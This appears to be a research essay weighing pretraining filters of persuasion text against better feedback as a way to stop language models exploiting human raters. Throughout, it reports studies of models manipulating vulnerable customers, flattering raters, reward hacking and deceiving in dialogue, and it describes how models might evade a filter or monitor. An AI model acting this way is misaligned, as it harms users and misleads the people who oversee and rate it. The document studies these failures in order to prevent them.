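Researchers could instead fine-tune every model on the same labelled examples, as Longpre and colleagues did, and then test the models on a kind of manipulation missing from those examples. Jiang and colleagues found that leaving one of four customer situations out of the training examples lowered their detectors' score from 84% to 73%, whereas leaving out a whole family of models lowered it by only 1.4 points. An unfiltered model might make up for the missing examples with what it learned in pretraining, while a filtered one might not. If exactly one of two models is right on 15% of the conversations,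 about 470 conversations are enough to detect a 5-point difference in accuracy with 80% power.

The main measure should be a yes-or-no judgement of whether a text is manipulative, because naming the tactic is harder, even for people. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), two researchers labelled the tactics in 100 chatbot replies. Their agreement with each other (kappa) was only 0.35–0.49, and a language model's agreement with them was 0.01–0.11.

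A test of how well the model recognizes manipulation would not show how much it manipulates, or vice versa. When given a sales goal, Gemini 3.6 Flash exploited customers' distress and money worries more than nearly any other model in Jiang and colleagues' study, but it was poor at judging such replies. GPT-5.4 mini was about equally poor at judging them, yet it advised a customer who was short of money against paying for the seat selection it was meant to sell.

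### One model to answer, another to review

A developer could also use the filtered model to write answers and an unfiltered model that has had no training on raters' approval to check them. The unfiltered model could read users' messages too, and add a note when one looked like a description of fraud. The filtered model could probably act on the note, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use knowledge from the prompt. The developer would have to keep these notes out of later training data, or the filtered model would learn from them what the filter had removed.

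Accurate warnings can protect people. In an experiment with 488 participants, Smith and colleagues used an interface to show some of them which tactics a chatbot was using, and those participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's hidden aim. But the tactics shown came from the chatbot's own plan, which a reviewer would not normally see.

A reviewer that sees only the conversation will make mistakes. Jiang and colleagues' detectors missed 15–29% of open models' manipulative sales pitches to vulnerable customers and 8–16% of those to matching customers who weren't vulnerable. The researchers suspect that manipulative replies are hard to tell from sympathetic ones because both mention the same troubles. False alarms may be a bigger problem. Suppose 1% of answers are manipulative, and the reviewer catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 answers, it would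 flag 80 manipulative ones and 495 harmless ones, so about six in seven flags would be wrong.

A developer could get a reviewer without another full pretraining run, either by using an unfiltered model it already has or by training a copy of the filtered model on the removed text. In the long term, running the reviewer takes more computation than creating it. If the reviewer is as large as the answering model and reads every question and answer once, it roughly doubles the computation per answer. A small detector would add much less, but it would need labelled examples and might miss new kinds of manipulation.

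This arrangement also means that the filter has to improve on what the reviewer achieves alone. Suppose an unfiltered model manipulates in 2% of its answers and a filtered one in 1%, and a reviewer misses a fifth of the cases from either. Manipulative answers that get through would then make up 1% of all answers with the filter alone, 0.4% with the reviewer alone, and 0.2% with both. Since the reviewer would help more than the filter in this case, any trial of the two together should include an unfiltered model with the same reviewer.

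The unfiltered model could also score answers during RLHF and mark down those that exploit raters. But the model being trained might then learn forms of manipulation that the scorer misses, so a different reviewer should check its answers after training.

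## Would the result hold for larger models?

Nearly all the filtering experiments described so far pretrained models with at most 7 billion parameters, because few groups can afford to pretrain larger ones several times. Commercial models are much larger and go through far more reinforcement learning. Filters that remove specialised knowledge have had a greater effect on larger models. The same may not be true of filters meant to reduce rater exploitation, because a larger model has more ways to make up for missing text, and a small model may be unable to exploit raters at all.

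### Filtered knowledge and model size

Rathi and Radford compared filtered and unfiltered models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, training the larger ones on more text. They estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical articles as well as each filtered model did. To match the largest model trained with medical tokens replaced by a blank marker, an unfiltered model would need about 7,000 times less compute than the filtered model had used. To match the largest model trained on filtered documents, it would need about 30 times less. Both ratios grew with model size.

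The calculation relies on the fact that an unfiltered model's loss falls roughly as a power of its training compute, *C*, so that the loss is proportional to *C*^(−α). On logarithmic scales this is close to a straight line. Rathi and Radford took a filtered model's loss, found the point on the line with the same loss, and compared the two amounts of compute. If *F* is the filtered model's loss and *U* is the loss of an unfiltered model trained with the same compute, the ratio is

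(*F* / *U*)^(1/α).

Because α is small, a modest difference in loss produces a very large ratio. With an illustrative α of 0.05, a ratio of 30 means the filtered model's loss is 19% higher, and the largest model's ratio of 7,000 means its loss is 56% higher, not that it has 7,000 times less medical knowledge.

The figure of 7,000 also seems to go beyond the data. If training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of size, so the largest model used about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. A model with a 7,000th of the largest model's compute would have about 22 million parameters, far fewer than the smallest model in the comparison. The ratio of 30 doesn't have this problem, and is the better guide for persuasion because persuasion is hard to filter word by word.

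Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters whose training data was filtered to remove cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. They suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can get from any text, while a larger model also learns what is specific to a subject, which it can't do if text on that subject has been removed. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

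If this explanation is right, the benefit of a filter depends on how much a model can still learn about the subject from the remaining text. Roland and colleagues also trained small models on children's stories with some topics removed. On stories about deadlines, the filtered model did as well as an unfiltered model 65% of the way through training. Persuasion is probably more like deadlines than nuclear physics in this respect, since so much ordinary writing shows how people react to one another.

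The trend also appears outside language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* compared protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, trained with and without viral sequences. One test measured how well their predictions of mutations' effects correlated with laboratory measurements. From the smallest to the largest size, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and 0.071 with it, so the gap widened. For other proteins, both kinds of model gained about 0.23.

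The unfiltered models predicted retrovirus sequences better than those of any other viral family, and retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the performance the largest filtered model lost in predicting viral sequences. Filtering can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned, so it has the most effect where the unfiltered model is strong.

Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored performance for less than $80, even for the largest model. The larger models learned more from each step but had a wider gap to close, so they needed more fine-tuning overall. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less medical text relative to their pretraining compute. The two results may be compatible, because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, while the protein models all trained on the same amount. Neither result shows how quickly feedback training would restore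 persuasion.

### How a larger model might get round the filter

Larger models usually train on more text, so a filter with the same accuracy leaves more persuasion text behind. Suppose 0.4% of the text that a filter keeps is persuasion text it missed. A training set of 20 billion tokens would then contain 80 million tokens of persuasion text, and one of 20 trillion would contain 80 billion, four times the smaller model's entire training data.

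Roland and colleagues tested what happens when a filter misses some of the text it is meant to remove. They labelled only half of the training data for models with 800 million parameters, and the filter kept all the unlabelled text, including any on the targeted subjects. The filtered models predicted text on those subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. A filter that misses half its targets may therefore achieve very little, even in a fairly small model.

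Finding the missed text may also become harder. Rathi and Radford used labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a developer training the most capable model has no stronger model to label its data. They also found that filters built from sentence or document labels fell further behind those built from token labels as models grew. This could be a problem for persuasion, where labelling whole passages is the practical choice.

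A model might also infer what the filter removed. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones. A model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without seeing any worked reasoning. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models, which suggests that such inference could become a bigger problem in larger ones.

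But those models had already learned about Paris. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-of-Context Reasoning* that in many such experiments, fine-tuning essentially pushed the model's internal activity in one constant direction, towards a general concept. Fine-tuning couldn't push a model towards a concept it had never learned. Inferring a removed subject from scratch is harder, though persuasion may be one of the easier subjects to infer. A model trained on millions of forum threads can learn that compliments tend to get warm replies, even if no remaining document explains why.

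Fine-tuning could also restore what the filter removed, because developers often use answers written by another model. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traced two unwanted behaviours in a version of Google's Gemini largely to the model that had written its fine-tuning answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with a different model's removed the behaviours, but leaving the prompts out did not. They did not study pretraining filters, but a filtered model could pick up flattery from an unfiltered model's answers in the same way. All the models in a filtering study should therefore be fine-tuned on answers written by people or by a model with little tendency to flatter.

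Rathi and Radford raise the possibility of U-shaped scaling, in which filtering becomes more effective up to some model size and then less so. Models that are capable enough might learn a subject from the few samples the filter misses, or from examples in the prompt, which they could find with a search tool. Rathi and Radford think filtering would remain useful even then, because a model that has to reason through an unfamiliar subject in writing gives monitoring software more to detect. Monitoring helps less with flattery, which a model can produce without writing out any reasoning.

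### Why medical text is a weak guide

Low loss on medical text means a model predicts the words of medical articles well. A model that predicts the words of sales manuals poorly could still persuade a rater using different words.

How much a model exploits raters depends on its persuasion knowledge, its general social reasoning, and the amount and variety of its reinforcement learning. These can grow at different rates. A filter may limit persuasion knowledge while social reasoning keeps improving, because much of the text from which models learn social reasoning remains. Developers can also increase reinforcement learning without making the model larger.

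Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe what reinforcement learning does to a trait with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, for a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the change in the trait's share of answers is

Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*,

where *z* is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, *w* is the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The covariance is zero if no answer has the trait, or if answers with the trait gain no more probability than the others. Estimates from their version of the equation closely tracked what happened in language models during reinforcement learning.

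If *k* is the average *w* of answers with the trait divided by the average *w* of the rest, the equation gives the same result as Shapira and colleagues' formula. We can use *k* to see how a filter's effect might change with scale. Suppose 20% of an unfiltered model's answers and 5% of a filtered model's initially contain misleading arguments. A weak model's misleading arguments hardly fool anyone, so *k* is close to 1. *k* rises as the arguments become more convincing or the training pressure increases.

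| *k* | Unfiltered, after training | Filtered, after training | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 21.6% | 5.5% | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 71.4% | 34.5% | 21.9 points |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 98.1% | −13.5 points |

The weak model's rise is so small that the difference in differences is tiny, even though the filter prevents most of the rise. In the middle case, the difference in differences is far larger. Under extreme pressure, the filter achieves almost nothing because both models mislead raters nearly all the time. If an experiment covered only the first two rows, comparing the differences in differences would make filtering look increasingly effective as models get larger.

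The variety of training tasks may matter as much as the amount of training. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick for defending wrong answers about stories earns reward only on story questions, whereas working out what the grader looks for can earn it on every task.

In the post's toy model, reward-seeking could start with a lower probability and still dominate after training if the training was varied enough. The starting probability it needed fell as variety increased, roughly in a straight line on logarithmic scales. Multiplying the variety of training by some fixed factor could therefore offset a filter that made reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start. A filter tested on one narrow task could look much better than it would in commercial training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written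 with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to check whether variety has this effect in real training.

There is less evidence about how often real training produces reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment in which Højmark and colleagues changed what versions of o3 believed about their grader. vigji used Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's training differed from o3's in many ways, so we can't tell whether size, the amount of reinforcement learning or something else explains the different results.

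A model's starting tendencies can also help filtering work. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which training favours behaviours that are already common. If clear, honest explanations make up 20% of a model's initial answers and flattery makes up 2%, and both earn the same reward, the first step of the simplest form of reinforcement learning pushes about ten times as hard towards the explanations. Larger models can answer more questions well, so they more often have an honest way to earn reward. Filtering might help them settle on it before they discover flattery.

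### A ladder of sizes and feedback budgets

Researchers would have to repeat the main comparison at several model sizes to see which of these effects is stronger. The table shows a possible set of sizes, with each model having three times as many parameters and three times as much text as the one before. The computing estimates are based on the 20,000 processor-hours that Tice and colleagues needed for a model of about 7 billion parameters. The last column covers the unfiltered, filtered and control models.

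| Parameters | Training tokens | H100 hours per model | H100 hours for three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 60 billion | 250 | 750 |
| 2.3 billion | 180 billion | 2,200 | 6,600 |
| 7 billion | 550 billion | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 21 billion | 1.65 trillion | 180,000 | 540,000 |

Training the two smallest models would together cost about an eighth as much as training the 7-billion-parameter model, so researchers could train each of the two several times to see how much the results vary by chance. The largest model would cost nine times as much as the one below it, and training it makes sense only if the three smaller models show a promising trend.

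Roland and colleagues offer a way to do fewer pretraining runs. Their method adds a small module to each layer for every subject a developer may want to remove. Text on that subject always updates its module but only sometimes updates the rest of the model, and switching the module off afterwards gives roughly the same result as filtering. One run could therefore produce both an unfiltered model and an approximately filtered one. In their test with half the labels missing, the method also removed much more of the subject than filtering did. They don't know whether the separation lasts through RLHF, so researchers should first compare the method with true filtering on a small model.

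Researchers should run two versions of the feedback training at each model size, one with a single kind of task and one with perhaps 30 kinds. They could save each model after, say, 500, 2,000 and 8,000 steps to compare different amounts of training. They should also compare models whose feedback training used the same amount of compute relative to pretraining. When Roland and colleagues tried to restore filtered subjects, they gave every model about half a million tokens. Restoring the subjects was harder in the larger models, but the sample was also a smaller fraction of their pretraining data. A fixed number of feedback steps could make filtering look more durable in large models for the same reason.

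Researchers need to decide in advance which trend would justify predictions about larger models. One suitable measure is the share of the rise in false approval that the filter prevents,

1 − (rise in the filtered model / rise in the unfiltered model).

If this share were 40%, 42% and 41% at the three smallest sizes, even after the longest and most varied feedback training, researchers could cautiously predict that the filter would still help at the next size. If it were 60%, 45% and 30% instead, it would be falling by 15 points with each threefold increase in size and, if that trend continued, would reach zero at about 63 billion parameters. Researchers should report the final rates alongside this share.

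Telling these two patterns apart takes a lot of data. If the unfiltered model's false approval rises by 20 points, estimating the share with a standard error of about 10 points takes roughly 2,500 judgements of wrong outputs per model and stage, or 30,000 for the filtered and unfiltered models at three sizes and both stages. Even then, the decline from 60% to 30% would be only about twice its standard error. Simulated raters could supply most of the judgements if human raters checked the smallest and largest models.

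A stricter test would use the results from the two smaller sizes to predict the result for the 7-billion-parameter models, and publish that prediction before those models are trained. If the prediction failed, there would be little reason to trust one for a commercial model, which requires extrapolating much further.

The prediction must also account for longer feedback training. A filter that only delays exploitation could work equally well at every model size in the study and still fail when a developer trains for much longer.

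### When small models show no effect

The smallest models on a ladder may also be uninformative, because they may be unable to exploit anyone. In the example with *k* = 1.1, the filter reduced misleading arguments from 20% to 5% before feedback training, yet the difference in differences was only 1.1 points. Detecting a difference that small would take about 28,000 answers per model and stage. A smaller study would probably find no significant effect, but the filter might still help a more persuasive model.

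The protein study shows how easily this could happen. Filtering significantly reduced the models' ability to predict the effects of mutations only at 650 million and 3 billion parameters. Researchers who had stopped at 150 million would have found no significant effect on this ability, even though filtering made the smaller models worse at predicting viral sequences. A persuasion filter might similarly raise a small model's loss on persuasive text but change how often raters approve wrong answers only in much larger models.

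The trend should include only model sizes at which the unfiltered model's false approval clearly rises, for example by at least 10 points. If it doesn't rise, researchers can show the same raters wrong answers written by a much stronger model. If the raters accept many more of these answers, the task is exploitable and the small model is too weak. If they reject these too, the task is unsuitable at any size.

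Researchers might be able to include smaller models by testing an easier exploit. Even a model with 0.8 billion parameters can learn to add compliments if a planted bias rewards them, so researchers could measure how much filtering delays this at every size. That trend would apply to simple flattery, but invented evidence and selective quotation take more skill, so tests of those would have to start with larger models.

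## How large a reduction would justify the cost?

A filter might reduce exploitation even in a large model and still be a poor use of money. To justify its cost, the reduction has to be large enough to detect, large enough to matter, and larger than the same money would buy elsewhere. These thresholds can differ widely. A study with 1,225 judgements per model and stage can detect an 8-point reduction in false approvals. A study a hundred times larger could detect a 0.8-point reduction, but few developers would pay for a reduction that small. In a product with many users, a 3-point reduction might be valuable, but most affordable studies would be too small to detect it.

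Researchers often decide by convention how large a difference matters. When Fein and colleagues checked whether their corrections had damaged reward models, they allowed a loss of up to 5 points of accuracy because about 5 points separated the top five models on a public leaderboard. That threshold is reasonable for comparing reward models, but it isn't based on how much harm a false approval causes.

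### A break-even rule

Let *d* be the reduction in the false approval rate, *N* the number of wrong outputs that people judge, *h* the average harm when they accept one, and *C* the cost of filtering. The filter pays for itself if

*d* × *N* × *h* > *C*.

Suppose filtering costs $5 million over a model's lifetime, people judge 1 million wrong outputs in that time, and the filter lowers the false approval rate from 65% to 57%. People then accept 80,000 fewer wrong outputs, so filtering recovers its cost if those outputs would have done an average of $62.50 of harm each. This 8-point drop is between a third and just under half the size of the rises in false approval that Wen and colleagues measured.

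The harm from each false approval is the hardest number to estimate. A wrong film release date costs almost nothing, while wrong tax advice can cost thousands of dollars. If each false approval does $5 of harm, the filter's benefit is $400,000, less than a tenth of its cost. At $500 each, the benefit is $40 million.

The number of wrong outputs matters just as much. A chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day and gets 1% of them wrong produces 365 million wrong answers a year. If users judged them all and the 8-point reduction held, the filter would break even if preventing each misjudgment were worth 17 cents. But the reduction would come from a study of paid raters on a few tasks, and users might respond differently.

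The rule assumes that both models give equally many wrong answers. If filtering makes the model less able, people will see more wrong answers, which offsets some of the benefit:

| Extra wrong outputs from the filtered model | Change in false approvals | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80,000 fewer | $62.50 |
| 5% | 51,500 fewer | $97 |
| 10% | 23,000 fewer | $217 |
| 15% | 5,500 more | None |

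Even this is generous to the filter, because it ignores the time people lose on the extra wrong answers that they reject.

### Pricing lost ability in compute

A developer could instead pay to restore the lost ability, for example by training for longer. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) show how to estimate the compute involved. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. One filter removed articles on biology, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then trained unfiltered models of four sizes and fitted a curve of loss against compute. They used the curve to estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model. The table shows how much less this was than the compute each filtered model had used.

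| Subject tested | Biology removed | Neighbouring subjects removed too |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% |

The negative figures are gains. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so general subjects made up more of the filtered models' training.

If the penalty is *x*, regaining the lost performance takes *x*/(1 − *x*) extra compute, which is 7.5% for a penalty of 7% and 203% for a penalty of 67%. Suppose pretraining costs $50 million, and running and testing a persuasion filter costs $1.2 million. If the filter's penalty on social reasoning is similar to the narrower filter's 7% penalty on medicine and chemistry, regaining the ability costs about $3.8 million, for a total of about $5 million. If the filter also removes fiction and dialogue, and the penalty is closer to the stricter filter's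 67%, the total is about $103 million and the break-even harm rises from $62.50 to about $1,280.

These estimates are rough. More training on filtered text may never restore an ability that depends on the missing text, in which case the estimates are too low. They are too high if a small amount of well-chosen text can restore the ability. The models were also tiny, and a lower loss on encyclopedia articles doesn't necessarily make a model more useful.

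Discarding text may harm performance more as models grow. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimated the best share of a web corpus to keep for scoring well on standard tests. With ten times as much compute, that share grew by a factor of about 1.4 for one corpus and 1.8 for another. The paper studied filtering for quality, but its results suggest that large models can benefit from text that small models are better off without.

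Running the classifier usually adds little compute. A model with *P* parameters uses about 2*P* operations to read a token. Training on that token takes about 6*P* by the usual formula, but took 8.32*P* in O'Brien and colleagues' runs, mainly because they repeated some calculations to save memory. At that rate, a 0.3-billion-parameter classifier that reads every token adds 1% to the compute for training a 7-billion-parameter model. If recognising flattery required an 8-billion-parameter classifier, the increase would be 27% for the same model but 0.4% for one with 500 billion parameters.

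### Percentages and averages that mislead

A developer could describe the same 8-point reduction as a 12% cut in false approvals or, if false approvals had risen by 20 points, as preventing 40% of the rise. The break-even rule uses only the 8 points. Relative figures are most misleading when the starting number is small, as when Chen and colleagues reported a 2.9-point drop as a 33% reduction. A filter that cut false approvals from 0.2% to 0.1% would halve them, but across a million wrong outputs it would prevent only 1,000 false approvals. Each of those would have to do $5,000 of harm to justify a cost of $5 million.

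A score averaged over tasks can make training look harmless when it reduces deception on some tasks but increases it on others. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared base models with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, including RLHF. Deception fell by as much as 70% in conversations about nutrition. In conversations about housing, where deceiving the other party helped the model reach its goal, deception rose by 32% in an 8-billion-parameter model and 235% in a 70-billion-parameter one.

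Averages over people have the same problem. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot learned to mislead the 2% of users who were vulnerable and treated the rest properly. If a filter halved this behaviour, the overall rate of harmful answers would drop by only 1 percentage point. In a million conversations, that is 10,000 fewer harmful answers, which would justify spending $5 million if each would have done $500 of harm. Encouraging someone to return to drugs probably does far more than $500 of harm.

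The number of false approvals can also fall while total harm rises. Suppose people accept 80,100 fewer trivial errors, which do $1 of harm each, but 100 more dangerous ones, which do $100,000 each. This might happen if the filtered model is worse at recognising fraud. The number of false approvals falls by 80,000, and the harm rises by almost $10 million. Researchers should therefore apply the rule to each level of severity separately and add up the results. They also need tests aimed at the serious cases. If a deception occurs once in 10,000 outputs, they would have to read about 30,000 random outputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

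### Paying for a delay

A filter may only delay exploitation, and the formula of Shapira and colleagues gives a rough idea of how long. In the earlier example, filtering cuts the starting share of flattering answers from 20% to 2%. With *k* = 10, the unfiltered model ends at 71% and the filtered one at 17%. The filtered model reaches 71% when *k* is about 122. If every flattering answer has the same reward advantage, the logarithm of *k* is proportional to the training pressure, so the filtered model needs about twice as much pressure as the unfiltered one to reach 71%.

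That delay is valuable to a developer who trains once and stops in time. Training less would be cheaper, but it would give up some real improvement, and in this example halving the pressure would still leave the unfiltered model at 44%.

The delay is worth less to a developer who keeps training the same model on new feedback. Suppose people judge the million wrong outputs evenly over a year, and after three months the filtered model gets false approvals as often as the unfiltered one. The filter then prevents 20,000 false approvals instead of 80,000, and the break-even harm rises to $250. The delay might still justify the filter's cost if the developer used those months to find and correct the errors in the ratings.

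A developer also cannot count on the delay that a study measures. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* rescaled some internal parameters of a filtered model without changing its outputs. After 293 updates on harmful material, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on its training examples without rescaling and 69.3% with it, about the same as an unfiltered model (68.9%). The experiment did not use human feedback, but it shows that a model's learning speed depends on more than which text a filter removed. A routine change to the training recipe might therefore shorten the delay.

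### What else the money could buy

Most alternatives to removing persuasion knowledge improve the feedback. The simplest is to give raters and reward models the full source material. The reward hacking in Wen and colleagues' reading task disappeared when replicators on ICLR Blogposts restored the missing text and also changed the model and instructions.

Developers can also collect feedback after the outcome is known. Real outcomes may take months, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate them when they trained the better of their two shopping assistants. They call this method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). Since the product's real features don't depend on what the assistant said, raising false hopes no longer earns a better rating.

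The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter assistant with simulated customers. Both measures run from −1 to 1, and the benefit is highest when the customer buys the cheapest suitable product.

| When the customer gave feedback | Rating | Benefit to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

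The last row suggests that the method doesn't need an expensive simulator. The 200 real people in the study gave both kinds of assistant almost the same immediate ratings, which might reassure a company worried about the lower ratings. Those who used the RLHS assistant also had a lower regret rate (23% instead of 64%).

These figures aren't false approval rates, so they aren't directly comparable to an 8-point reduction. Still, they show a large benefit in real people, and persuasion filtering doesn't yet have such a result. The method also had some effect beyond shopping. On one set of tests for invented facts, average accuracy was 50% after RLHS and 43% after training on immediate feedback.

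RLHS suits decisions with clear consequences. It is less suited to an essay on the French Revolution, because later events won't show the reader that the essay was wrong. Consequences can also take a long time to appear, but Liang and colleagues prove a bound on the error from waiting only *N* periods. If each period counts γ times as much as the one before, the error is at most γ^(*N*+1) of the largest possible difference in total value. With γ = 0.9 per week, that is 31% after ten weeks and 11% after twenty.

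A third option is to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops RLHF from increasing agreement with false beliefs. For a given question, it is

ln(*k*) / β

when *k* is above 1, and zero otherwise. Subtracting it from the reward of every agreeing answer cancels the advantage exactly, so agreement ends where it started. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this in a full training run. It needs a detector that recognises agreement, including agreement by hint or selective framing, and the model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They also conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement more than independent raters do. If so, developers could reduce the problem just by having different people write the questions and rate the answers.

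Fein and colleagues tried the cheaper correction, which deletes a single direction from a reward model's internal activity. It failed for sycophancy but worked better against other biases. Their reward models were an average of 22.6% less accurate when the correct answer included a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", and the correction reduced this bias. It could therefore discourage false certainty, one of the exploits a persuasion filter is meant to prevent. Deleting a direction linked to length also slightly raised the reward models' average accuracy, from 62.1% to 62.8%, when each picked the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems.

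Like filtering, adding good examples to pretraining changes the model and leaves the feedback alone. It worked much better than filtering in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, but *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) is a reason for caution. It trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. The documents were meant to keep a model that learned to hack its reward from becoming misaligned in other ways, but they failed. Examples of honest assistants might work better, since these documents excused a bad habit and came after pretraining. Even so, a developer can't assume that a model will act on what its training documents describe.

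### Measuring what the filter adds

A developer who can afford to filter pretraining data can also afford most of these remedies, so the filter should be judged by how much it adds to them. Suppose raters accept 65% of the unfiltered model's wrong answers and 57% of the filtered model's, and better feedback lowers these figures to 50% and 48%. With better feedback, the filter reduces acceptance by 2 points instead of 8, which raises the break-even harm from $62.50 to $250.

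The filter could also add more than this. In Shapira and colleagues' idealised model, a perfect reward correction stops flattery from rising, while a filter lowers the level it starts from. With the same starting shares and *k* = 10, the results are:

| Remedy | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Reward correction | 20% |
| Filter | 17% |
| Both | 2% |

To find out which pattern holds, researchers should give the filtered and unfiltered models both ordinary feedback training and the best available alternative. This needs no extra pretraining, and feedback training is comparatively cheap. The judgements could be expensive, though, because detecting a 2-point effect takes sixteen times as many as detecting an 8-point one.

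### Whether to pay for a modest effect

The best argument for using a filter with a modest effect is that developers don't need to know in advance how raters go wrong. A reward correction works only for a bias that someone has identified and can detect, and hindsight works only where outcomes become known. A filter might make a model less manipulative in cases that neither covers, such as private advice whose consequences the developer never learns about. If some of those cases are very harmful, preventing even a few could matter more than preventing thousands of ordinary mistakes. A narrow filter might also reduce the model's abilities only slightly, and might even improve its performance on unrelated subjects, as the biology filters did.

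Filtering persuasion knowledge out of the pretraining data leaves the faulty ratings in place. In every later round of training, those ratings will still reward whatever exploit the model finds next, including ones that involve no persuasion. Better feedback removes that incentive, and developers can test it on a finished model and drop it if it fails, whereas adding or removing a filter requires a new pretraining run. The filter is also likely to weaken model abilities that people use all the time, such as understanding what someone wants.

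For most developers, the argument against filtering out persuasion knowledge is stronger at present, because they can improve the feedback sooner and at less risk. They can then calculate the most a filter could be worth before pretraining anything. If false approvals still rise by 4 percentage points with better feedback, a filter that prevented the whole rise would avoid 40,000 false approvals in a million wrong outputs. If the filter cost $5 million, each of those false approvals would have to do at least $125 of harm to justify the cost, and more if the filter prevented only part of the rise.
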